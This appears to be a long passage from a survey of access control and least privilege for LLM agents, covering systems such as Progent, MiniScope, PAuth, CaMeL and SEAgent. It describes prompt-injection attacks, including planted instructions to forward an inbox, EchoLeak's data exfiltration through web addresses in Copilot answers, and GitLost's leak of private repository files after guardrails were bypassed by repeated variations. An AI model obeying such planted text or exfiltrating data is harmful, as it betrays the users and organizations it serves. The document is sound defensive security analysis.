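In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model write the rule and update it as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email from Alice:

1. The rule-writing model sees the request and the list of tools. Its first rule allows only a search for Alice's email, because the request reveals nothing more.
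2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a new rule that also allows the agent to read emails and post to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, compares the two rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rule P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where P′ is the new rule. A rule that allows nothing extra takes effect at once. This one allows more, so it needs approval.
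4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule to messages to that name. The narrower rule needs no approval.
5. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails. If the instruction tricks the model into proposing such a rule, the solver detects the expansion and holds it for approval.

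Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with a marginal reduction for some models. Wrongful refusals would lower the completion rate only if they stopped the agent from finishing a task.

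These tests used a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates came from the rule-writing model's judgement. When a person reviewed the first rule and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to having a model write the rule at all, because it can misread an instruction to follow least privilege. They start instead from OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without the password. Services divide OAuth permissions into scopes, such as one for reading email and a broader one for reading and deleting it.

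MiniScope ranks scopes by how many tools each one permits. The agent submits a plan, and an optimization program finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers every call in it. The user approves any new scope. The agent never holds the user's credentials, and MiniScope checks each call before passing it to the service.

Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they asked models to choose the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models found it in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open-source models in 20 to 34 percent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18 to 60 percent, depending on the type of user. The evaluation measured the size of the permission sets, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope would stop or how many tasks agents would complete.

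The design has two weaknesses. A scope for sending email covers every recipient, so MiniScope doesn't restrict arguments such as the recipient's address. The plan also comes from an agent that Zhu and colleagues do not trust. If a planted instruction has already changed the plan, the program finds the smallest set of permissions for the wrong plan, and only the user can catch the mistake.

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, controls arguments, including ones that nobody knows when the task begins. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Citibank a quarter of their Citibank balance from their Chase account. No fixed limit can express that amount, because it depends on the balance. Under PAuth, each bank receives the user's request and uses a model to translate it into a formula for the call it should expect. Chase's formula is a transfer to Citibank of the balance divided by four. Citibank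 signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars but asks the user to approve a payment of 101 dollars.

In a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built themselves, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls. Even if the tasks were a random sample, 100 successes would be compatible with a wrongful refusal rate as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The result depends on the strong assumptions that each request is unambiguous, that the user reviews it carefully, and that each server's model translates it correctly. Every service would also have to adopt PAuth.

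### When a model writes the rule

A fixed rule was meant to make security independent of a model's judgement. If a model writes the rule, an error in its judgement becomes an error in the rule, and the checker will enforce it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on these grounds, arguing that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that hostile tool results might lead an update to relax those policies.

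One reply is to write the rule before the agent reads anything from outside. Progent writes its first rule from only the user's request and the tool list, and without any updates that rule reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), similarly sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any text from the repository is available. Attackers then can't influence the rule, but the model may still misunderstand the user, as the failures in Zhu and colleagues' comparison show.

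Sharma and colleagues give their model the narrower job of translating a clear request into a restricted form of code. Anything that doesn't match this code goes to the user, so they expect most errors to cause extra approval requests, not security breaches. That is plausible when the code is too narrow or simply wrong, but if it is too broad, the user gets no warning.

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve exceptions. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a person who almost always says yes is likely to miss the rare one that isn't. Progent should reduce this problem, since only 6 percent of its updates needed approval.

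Silverlock has people write the rules for types of task instead of single requests. A finance team might write one template that lets a reconciliation agent read three tables and post to one channel. Each run gets only what the template, the person who started it and company policy all allow. A run can lose permissions after it reads sensitive data but can never gain any. Logs record which permissions went unused and which refusals coincided with failed work, and the template's owner decides whether to change it for future runs. Repeated refusals alone don't justify a change, because an attacker could cause them.

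Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, would accept more judgement in access decisions. They want a separate reasoning engine to decide what an agent may disclose, based on relationships, setting and intent. Their position paper has no experiments. The engine would also need protection against persuasive text.

### Whether a task's needs are known beforehand

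All these systems assume that someone can say what a task needs before the agent carries it out. The benchmark results support this for clearly stated tasks. Shi and colleagues say their first rules succeeded because many requests in AgentDojo have well-defined goals.

People often give vaguer instructions. Surapani and colleagues mention "triage these tickets", which states a goal without specifying the operations, objects or recipients. The bookkeeper's request to process the new invoices also names no supplier, amount or account. A rule for Keller's invoice is possible only because the job has a regular form and the company keeps records that the agent can't change. When Keller really moves to a new bank, the rule will block a legitimate payment until someone updates the file.

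Coding is harder, because a programmer often has to attempt a repair to find out what it requires. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failed test can't also change the system that releases the software. But it notes that nobody has tested how well run-time policy checks work in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands. An instruction to run a command there may be an attack or an ordinary part of the job.

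A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose the invoice agent can confirm a delivery from either the ledger or the warehouse's emails. Permission to read either one is enough, but neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this problem and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their optimum is unique. An optimization program can still choose by assigning weights to permissions, but then which set counts as "least" depends partly on who set the weights.

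Parkinson and colleagues accept that estimates of a task's needs will sometimes be too narrow or too broad. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more temporarily, within limits its owner sets in advance. Each loan uses part of a budget that refills over time. The agent's planner is told how much each loan uses, so it can choose a way to do the job that uses less or return a permission early.

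The price depends partly on what the permission allows. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, through a multiplier of 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of that combination already present in the session. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. With one of the three present the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third.

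The invoice agent would hit this ceiling every morning because it needs to read strangers' emails, look up bank details and make payments in one session. The company would have to split the work into separate sessions or relax the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues present their model as a research agenda and have not tested whether it works in practice. The model also leaves the owner to decide the outer limit beforehand, although a limit for all of an agent's work is easier to state than the exact needs of each task.

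### Task-based permissions before AI agents

Critics can fairly say that this view rediscovers an old idea. As *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) notes, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle already referred to the privileges "necessary to complete the job". In 1997, Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu published a family of models called task-based authorization controls (TBAC), in which a permission becomes active when a workflow reaches the step that needs it and lapses afterwards. Cisco now uses the same abbreviation for task, tool and transaction-based access control, which it presents as a new model for agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace priced access to a 2004 proposal for the intelligence community.

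Surapani and colleagues concede that none of the individual principles in their review is new. Silverlock says much the same about least privilege, but argues that policies that companies once reviewed every quarter must now adjust in real time. In the 1990s, the designer of a purchasing workflow drew its steps in advance and could attach permissions to each one. For an agent, someone or something has to derive the permissions from a sentence describing the task, and Progent and PAuth try to automate this.

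Given this history, the two views seem less opposed. Both put a fixed check outside the model, and the second adds a narrower rule within the account's limits. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines them. A role sets the maximum permissions, a classifier selects the permissions for the task, and company policy forbids dangerous combinations.

Even a perfect task rule leaves some choices to the model. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product among several valid options. If the bookkeeper asked the invoice agent to choose a paper supplier and place an order, a persuasive email could determine which one it chose, even though every tool call would match the rule.

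## Third view: privilege is everything an agent can bring about

In this section, "privilege" means authority, which is every effect a subject can bring about, directly or through others. People who hold the third view think a list of permissions can't fully describe an agent's privilege, because what the agent can bring about depends on how its permissions combine and on how other programs and people respond to it. For example, if an agent's persuasive email can decide which supplier gets an order, part of the agent's power lies outside any list of permitted tool calls.

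*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) separates permission from authority with an example about a system file, `/etc/passwd`. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob doesn't, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob can read the file without anyone changing or breaking a rule. He then has authority to read it, but not permission. That authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her willingness to pass the text on, and an access matrix records only the permissions.

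The invoice agent has this kind of authority over the supplier folder, although it is only permitted to read it. Suppose a stranger posing as Keller Paper writes that Keller has changed banks, and the model reports this to the bookkeeper as confirmed. The bookkeeper tells the purchasing clerk, who updates Keller's file. The next morning, the agent pays Keller's invoice into the stranger's account. Even the rule for a single invoice allows the payment, because the account matches the one on file. The agent's authority over the folder depends on the clerk, since a careful clerk would telephone Keller before changing the file.

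Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's least privilege means least permission or least authority. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to all the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets the user's commands, opens both files and passes them to `cat`, so `cat` needs access only to those two. On ordinary systems, however, both programs run with all the user's permissions.

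### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave its compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's directory, SYSX, so that it could keep a file, (SYSX)STAT, on how people used the programming language. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one chose (SYSX)BILL, which held the billing records. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

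Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission for SYSX and the permissions of the user who ran it. The programmers had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. The compiler couldn't refuse all names in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files there unprotected. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two.

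Security researchers call this kind of power ambient authority. A program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system checks whether the program has permission, regardless of where the name came from. The invoice agent's bank credential works this way, so the bank accepts a payment whether the account number came from the supplier's file or a stranger's email.

Hardy's solution was capabilities. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without a capability for (SYSX)BILL could not select that file. The compiler would use a separate capability for its statistics. Capabilities solve less of the problem for an agent. The compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for each output, but a model with several capabilities chooses among them based on its context, which may include text from a stranger. Capabilities limit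 the damage to what the agent's own capabilities allow, but the model can still use the wrong one.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the personnel database but the agent can, so the agent should act with the employee's permissions.

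That solution won't work for suppliers, because every correctly paid invoice also meets the four conditions: Keller has no permission to move the company's money, the agent does, Keller sends an invoice, and the agent pays it. Honest and fraudulent invoices differ in whether the company owes the money, which permissions don't record.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Saltzer and Schroeder showed that it is awkward to find out whether a user such as O'Hara could ever gain access to a file. A year later, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer such questions for every system.

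Their model adds commands to the access matrix. A command checks for certain rights and, if it finds them, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not already contain it. A matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Since owners may share files on purpose, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether anyone else could pass the right on.

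Their proof uses the matrix to imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. In the proof:

1. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The rights it holds over itself record the symbol in that square and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's state.
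2. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that replaces some rights with others. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.
3. The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that predicted every leak would therefore also predict whether every machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The result shows that no single algorithm can decide safety for all systems, but people can still prove that a specific system is safe. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a system from the same year whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Safety is also decidable whenever no command can create subjects or objects, although Harrison and colleagues show that the calculation may be impractically slow.

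The invoice agent has a fixed set of tools, and none of them can change a permission, so no right can leak. If the agent could start sub-agents and give them permissions, leaks would be harder to rule out. The problem would stay manageable if sub-agents could receive only permissions that their parent holds and pass them only to their own sub-agents, because then no permission would leave the group formed by the agent and its sub-agents.

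Undecidability is therefore a weak argument for the third view. A better argument is that information can spread without any right leaking. For example, a stranger who receives Keller's bank details by email gains no right to the supplier folder.

One can check for this too by drawing an arrow for every read and every message that the rules allow, then looking for a path from the folder to the stranger. If there is no path, the data can't get there by any route on the map. If there is one, the data might get there, depending on what the programs and people along the path do. Miller and Shapiro point out that this method treats every program as hostile. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter limit.

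### Nine paths for data

The invoice agent can read confidential information from three sources: the supplier folder, the ledger and the mailbox. It can also send text out of the company in three ways. It can send an email, or request a web page whose address contains the data, which the site's owner then receives. It can also write the data in a payment reference, the line of text that the recipient of a bank payment sees. Three sources and three channels make nine paths:

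| Source | Email | Web request | Payment reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier folder | Send a stranger Keller's contract | Put Keller's account number in a web address | Pay a stranger one cent, with Keller's account number as the reference |
| Ledger | Tell Keller what its rivals charge | Put last month's total spending in a web address | Pay Keller, with a rival's price as the reference |
| Mailbox | Forward one supplier's complaint to another | Put a login code from a message in a web address | Pay a stranger one cent, with the login code as the reference |

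The agent's list of permissions includes the sources and the channels, but none of the nine paths. Removing any one permission closes three of them, at very different costs:

| Permission removed | Paths that close | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Web connections, except to the bank and the mail service | The three through web requests | Look things up online |
| Sending email | The three through email | Confirm payments |
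| Making payments | The three through payment references | Pay invoices |
| Reading the supplier folder | The three from the folder | Check account numbers |
| Reading the ledger | The three from the ledger | Check orders |
| Reading the mailbox | The three from the mailbox | Receive invoices |

Removing the mailbox would also cut off the main route for planted instructions, so the other six paths would be much less dangerous.

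Suppose the company restricts web connections, which leaves six paths. It then changes the payment tool so that the harness fills in the reference with the order number, and changes the email tool so that it sends only the standard confirmation. This closes the other six, but the credentials at the bank and the mail server permit exactly what they did before. The same account permissions are therefore compatible with six paths or none. (The agent could still hide a number in the cents of a payment, but this count excludes covert channels, as Miller and Shapiro's analysis does.)

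Someone who prefers permission lists can reply that the list should describe the model's tools, not the account's credentials. Miller and Shapiro's analysis supports that reply, since they say that permission depends on where one draws the boundary between the system that sets the rules and the programs that run under them, whereas authority does not. A list of tools would be more informative, but someone would still have to look for the paths from sources to channels. A tool for reading a calendar and sending invitations would give the agent a fourth source and a fourth channel, raising the number of paths from nine to sixteen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to review each capability both alone and in combination.

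### The Rule of Two

Parkinson and colleagues took their forbidden combination from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: untrusted input, sensitive access, and a way to change something or send information out. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of its user's inbox to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it.

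Without untrusted input, the invoice agent would read only messages from known suppliers, though a dishonest supplier could still plant an instruction. Without sensitive access, it couldn't check or pay invoices. The remaining option is to have a person approve each email and payment, but then the agent would save the bookkeeper much less work.

The Rule of Two is coarser than a count of paths. Restricting the agent's web connections closes three paths, but the agent still has all three properties because it can send email. Meta says the rule also doesn't cover harm that an agent causes by mistake. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no tests of the rule.

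An agent's authority also depends on what it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues note that information stays in the context after the permission to read it has ended. In their model, a session keeps each property until the system discards the context, and sub-agents inherit them. Two agents with identical permissions can therefore have different authority if only one of them has read the supplier folder.

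### Authority across several agents

Suppose the company adds an agent that updates supplier files from suppliers' emails. This file agent can't make payments, and the invoice agent can't change the files. Neither can redirect a payment alone, but together they can, because the file agent writes the account number that the invoice agent uses.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If an arrow ran from the file agent to the payment agent, the file agent's effective autonomy would include making payments. To count, a combination must also span enough of the organization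 to reach a threshold the company sets.

The span between actions on two different resources is F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering have a span of 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which is also the threshold.

Parisel describes the method as conservative, because it assumes influence along every arrow succeeds. But it can miss real dangers, because the span measures distance within the company, not harm. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of Finance have a span of only about 0.05. If all the invoice records belonged to Finance, Parisel's example threshold would leave no arrow between the file agent and the invoice agent. The company could lower the threshold, but would then have more harmless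 combinations to review.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, by the independent researcher Lucian Zhu (2026), distinguishes what an agent can use from what its decisions can change. The paper uses Permission for the files, tools and channels available to an agent, and Privilege for the organizational changes its decisions may cause, such as approving a proposal or starting another agent. An agent that can only read proposals and answer "approve" has little Permission but may have a great deal of Privilege.

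Zhu's Privilege is narrower than authority because software outside the model grants and enforces both Privilege and Permission for one task at a time. His design suggests that a list can cover more of an agent's power if it includes decisions as well as access. He acknowledges that a shared credential, or a tool that bypasses the harness, would defeat this control. He has built a prototype but has so far tested it only on a small scale.

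### Whether this was always true of programs

Critics can object that ordinary programs have always had more authority than their permissions show, and Hardy's compiler is an example. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also says that the confused deputy problem is not specific to AI agents. But it considers agents built on language models particularly susceptible, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

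Surapani and colleagues list three differences from the operating-system case. The agent's choice of action depends on its prompt and can vary from run to run. Its authority comes through a chain of people, agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, not as an explicit call to the program.

In their example, a user asks an agent only to summarize invoices. An email among the invoices contains a payment request, which the agent hands to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller but can't detect that an email caused the call.

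Ordinary software often chains services too, so the chain matters less than the fact that the agent's next step depends on text it has read. A conventional invoice program with the same permissions would have the same nine possible paths, but a reviewer could rule most of them out by reading its code, as with the backup program. Reading the agent's harness code rules out only the paths that the harness blocks. Tests of the model show only how it responded to the messages tested, and a stranger can write a different one afterwards.

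A bug can also put a conventional program under an attacker's control, so the agent's maximum authority is no greater than the program's. But programmers can fix the bug, while an agent has to act on what it reads to do its job, so the company can rule out much less of the agent's maximum authority.

Authority is harder to manage than permission. According to Miller and Shapiro, the system that sets the rules can change only permissions, so a company can't grant or revoke authority directly. The effects of an action also have no natural end. OpenAI suggests stopping at the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For Keller's new bank account, the clerk's decision is independent only if the clerk checks with Keller.

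## What an agent can read, and how reading changes what it does

Administrators usually treat read access as safer than write access and grant it more freely, because an account that can only read can't delete a file or make a payment. GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, lets AI agents do routine work in a project's repositories. It gives them read-only permissions by default and requires explicit approval for writes.

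In this section, "read access" means permission. The three views disagree about how much authority comes with it.

### Three effects of one email

A file's read bit controls who can obtain its contents. When an agent reads something, the text also enters its context, where it can influence the agent's later actions, and parts of it can reappear in what the agent writes.

Suppose Keller Paper emails an invoice for 1,840 euros. In the same email, it complains that the last payment came three weeks late and asks for future confirmations to go to a new address.

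| Effect | What happens with Keller's email | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent obtains the amount, the complaint and the new address | Whether the mail token permits reading |
| Steering | The model puts 1,840 euros into the payment call and may send the confirmation to the new address | How the model responds to the text |
| Resurfacing | An hour later, another supplier asks why its payment is late, and the model replies that Keller has had the same trouble | What the agent writes next, and to whom |

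Only disclosure appears in the agent's original list of permissions. Keller's email isn't an attack, and some of the steering is necessary because the agent couldn't pay the invoice if it ignored the amount. The resurfacing is an ordinary indiscretion.

Data also affects what conventional programs do, but their code limits how. A conventional invoice program might take the amount from a fixed field and ignore the rest of the email. Christodorescu and colleagues think an agent reading data is more like dynamic code loading, where a program fetches new code while it runs. Web browsers do this whenever a page loads a script from another site. The browser tracks which address the script came from and restricts what the script can do. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no dependable way to limit its effects.

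Agents need to change their plans in response to what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful change from a prompt injection by the source of the text and how much it changes the plan, neither of which file permissions record.

### Secrecy and integrity rules from the 1970s

Security researchers studied both steering and resurfacing long before language models. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published a model of secrecy for military computers. Every subject and object has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. If L(s) is the subject's level and L(o) is the object's, then:

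- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- s may write to o only if L(o) ≥ L(s).

The read rule stops people from reading documents above their clearance. The write rule stops a program working at the secret level from copying what it reads into an unclassified file, whether through malice or carelessness. The write rule therefore addresses resurfacing, which an access matrix alone does not. If the company classed Keller's complaint as confidential, an agent working at that level couldn't email another supplier at all.

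Kenneth Biba reversed the inequalities in 1977 to protect integrity, meaning how far people can rely on data. With I for the integrity level, his strict policy has these rules:

- s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s).
- s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

The rule against reading less trusted data fits AI agents closely. If payments require high integrity and strangers' emails have low integrity, an agent that makes payments may not read the mailbox. Biba also described a more flexible version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a subject may read anything, but its integrity level then falls to the lower of its own level and the object's, min(I(s), I(o)). Under this policy, the agent could read a stranger's email but could not make payments afterward.

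Biba's work recognized that reading could be dangerous for a program before AI agents existed. Yet ordinary file systems rarely enforce his rules or Bell and LaPadula's, probably for practical reasons. Someone has to label every file correctly, and owners lose the freedom to share files as they like. As a process keeps reading, its secrecy level also rises and its integrity level falls, until it can do little useful work. Organizations then have to exempt trusted programs, and each exemption is a possible way around the rules. Windows enforces part of Biba's model by default. It stops low-integrity programs from changing higher-integrity files but lets higher-integrity programs read lower-integrity ones.

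That compromise suits most software, which an untrusted file can harm only through a bug, but it doesn't suit an agent.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's material. It searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot could draw on the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history.

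Ravia's team at the security company Aim found that an outsider could obtain some of this material by sending an employee one email. When the employee asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the outsider's email alongside internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software requested that address without a click, which sent the data to the outsider.

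Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. It only had to read, then write an answer for its own user, and the software that displayed the answer sent the data out. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, a filter for external links and a list of sites from which the display could load images, but the researchers got past all three.

Ravia compares the model to a set-user-ID program, because the outsider had no access to the company's files but could use the model's access through the email. He calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

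Aim reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed this way. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a similar flaw, since fixed, in ChatGPT's Deep Research when users connected it to Gmail. In that case, the research service itself sent the request carrying the data, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it.

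### GitHub Agentic Workflows

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a comparable problem in GitHub's Agentic Workflows and named it GitLost. Outsiders can post requests and bug reports, called issues, in a public repository. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the workflow that Noma tested started when GitHub's automation assigned an issue. The workflow could read that issue, reply with a comment, and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

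Noma posted a GitHub issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README, a project's introductory file, from one private and one public repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers tried variations until one worked.

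GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) includes "stage and vet all writes" among its design principles. The workflow had very little write access, and its owner had approved it to post comments. The harm came from what the agent had read before commenting.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that Noma instead proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. There may be no code fix for the model's tendency to follow planted text, but the leak was avoidable. An agent seldom needs to read private repositories to answer an issue in a public one, and without that permission the same issue could not have exposed a private file.

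### Documents that were open but hard to find

An assistant can also expose information when nobody attacks it. Suppose someone saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that all staff can open. Few people know the spreadsheet exists, and its file name doesn't indicate what it contains. An employee asks an assistant what a typical bookkeeper earns, and the assistant's search finds the spreadsheet and quotes from it.

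The employee always had permission to open the file, but the company had relied, perhaps without realizing it, on the file being hard to find. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, making a related point about GitLost. In his view, a private repository was an organizational boundary rather than a security one, and it held only while every reader was a human employee.

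An ordinary search engine could also have found the spreadsheet, but an assistant makes discovery more likely because it searches by meaning and can combine passages from documents the user didn't name. The company should still use the conventional remedy, which is to correct the folder's permissions and keep the folder out of the assistant's search until then.

### Filtering text before the model reads it

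Software can filter search results before they reach the model, first removing documents the user has no permission to open, then removing anything whose source isn't trusted enough for the task. The permission filter wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read both the outsider's email and the internal documents. A trust filter could have stopped it, but Copilot would then have been unable to use email from outside.

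GitHub has built a trust filter for its workflows. It ranks merged code highest, followed by content from a project's owners, members and collaborators, then content from other contributors, then content from unknown users. Project owners can also block specific people. If a public repository has no setting of its own, GitHub removes everything below the second level before it reaches the model. Private repositories have no automatic filter.

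Under that default, an issue from a stranger would never reach the agent. It is unclear whether the filter was active in Noma's test. A project that wants an agent to sort strangers' issues has to lower the threshold, which also lets in planted instructions. Maintainers can instead approve individual issues with a label or a thumbs-up. The bookkeeper could similarly approve the first email from a new supplier.

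The filter is part of a larger design that covers secrecy as well. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, each agent and each resource carries a set of secrecy tags, S, and a set of integrity tags, I. For an agent a and a resource r, the rules are:

| Operation | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| a reads r | S(r) ⊆ S(a) | I(r) ⊇ I(a) |
| a writes to r | S(r) ⊇ S(a) | I(r) ⊆ I(a) |

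These are Bell and LaPadula's rules and Biba's strict rules, with sets of tags in place of levels. A small reference monitor compares the sets without interpreting the tags. GitHub tracks secrecy but doesn't yet block anything based on it. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter therefore can't prevent leaks from one repository to another, like the one in GitLost after the planted issue reached the agent.

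Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands in it. This gives up less than leaving the text out, but the model may fail to follow the instruction, as with any written instruction.

### Tracking information after the model reads it

Information-flow tracking lets an agent read untrusted text but restricts what it can do with it afterwards.

CaMeL does this by dividing the work between two models, as *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. One model plans the tool calls and sees only the user's request. The other processes the text that the tools return, but can't influence which calls are made. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the plan is written as code, so software can check in advance which calls it makes and where each value goes. In the invoice example, the plan would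 be to read the email, extract the amount, check it against the ledger and pay. A planted instruction to forward the mailbox would have no effect, because the plan contains no such step.

Planted text can still change the values the plan uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker's text replaced the ID, so CaMeL carried out the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Tracking the ID's source couldn't reveal the mistake, because the owner had asked the agent to take the ID from that message. Only an independent record could have revealed it, such as a list of family members, which would serve the same purpose as the invoice agent's ledger.

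Fixing the plan in advance also makes an agent less flexible. If a user asks it to do whatever Alice's email says, nobody can write the full plan before the agent reads the email.

Ji and colleagues' own system, SEAgent, allows the agent to plan as it reads. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever the owners of individual files prefer. It works as follows:

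1. Before the agent starts, a model proposes labels for each tool, and a person corrects them. The labels state, for example, whether a tool's results are trusted and whether its actions are sensitive.
2. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flowing between the user, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it looks for forbidden paths in the graph. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that changes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks paths from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool.
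4. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in tests on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without protection, 39.14 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 7 to 80 percent on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. SEAgent's checks rely on labels and paths, so an attacker gains little by rewording a planted instruction. A wrong label would be a more serious weakness, because the system allows whatever no rule forbids.

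To find out how much the protection interferes with legitimate work, Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank. They measured the percentage of tool calls and arguments that matched the correct answer:

| Tools needed for the task | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82 | 77.78 |
| Two | 74.39 | 50.00 |
| Three or more | 66.67 | 77.78 |
| All tasks | 72.97 | 68.29 |

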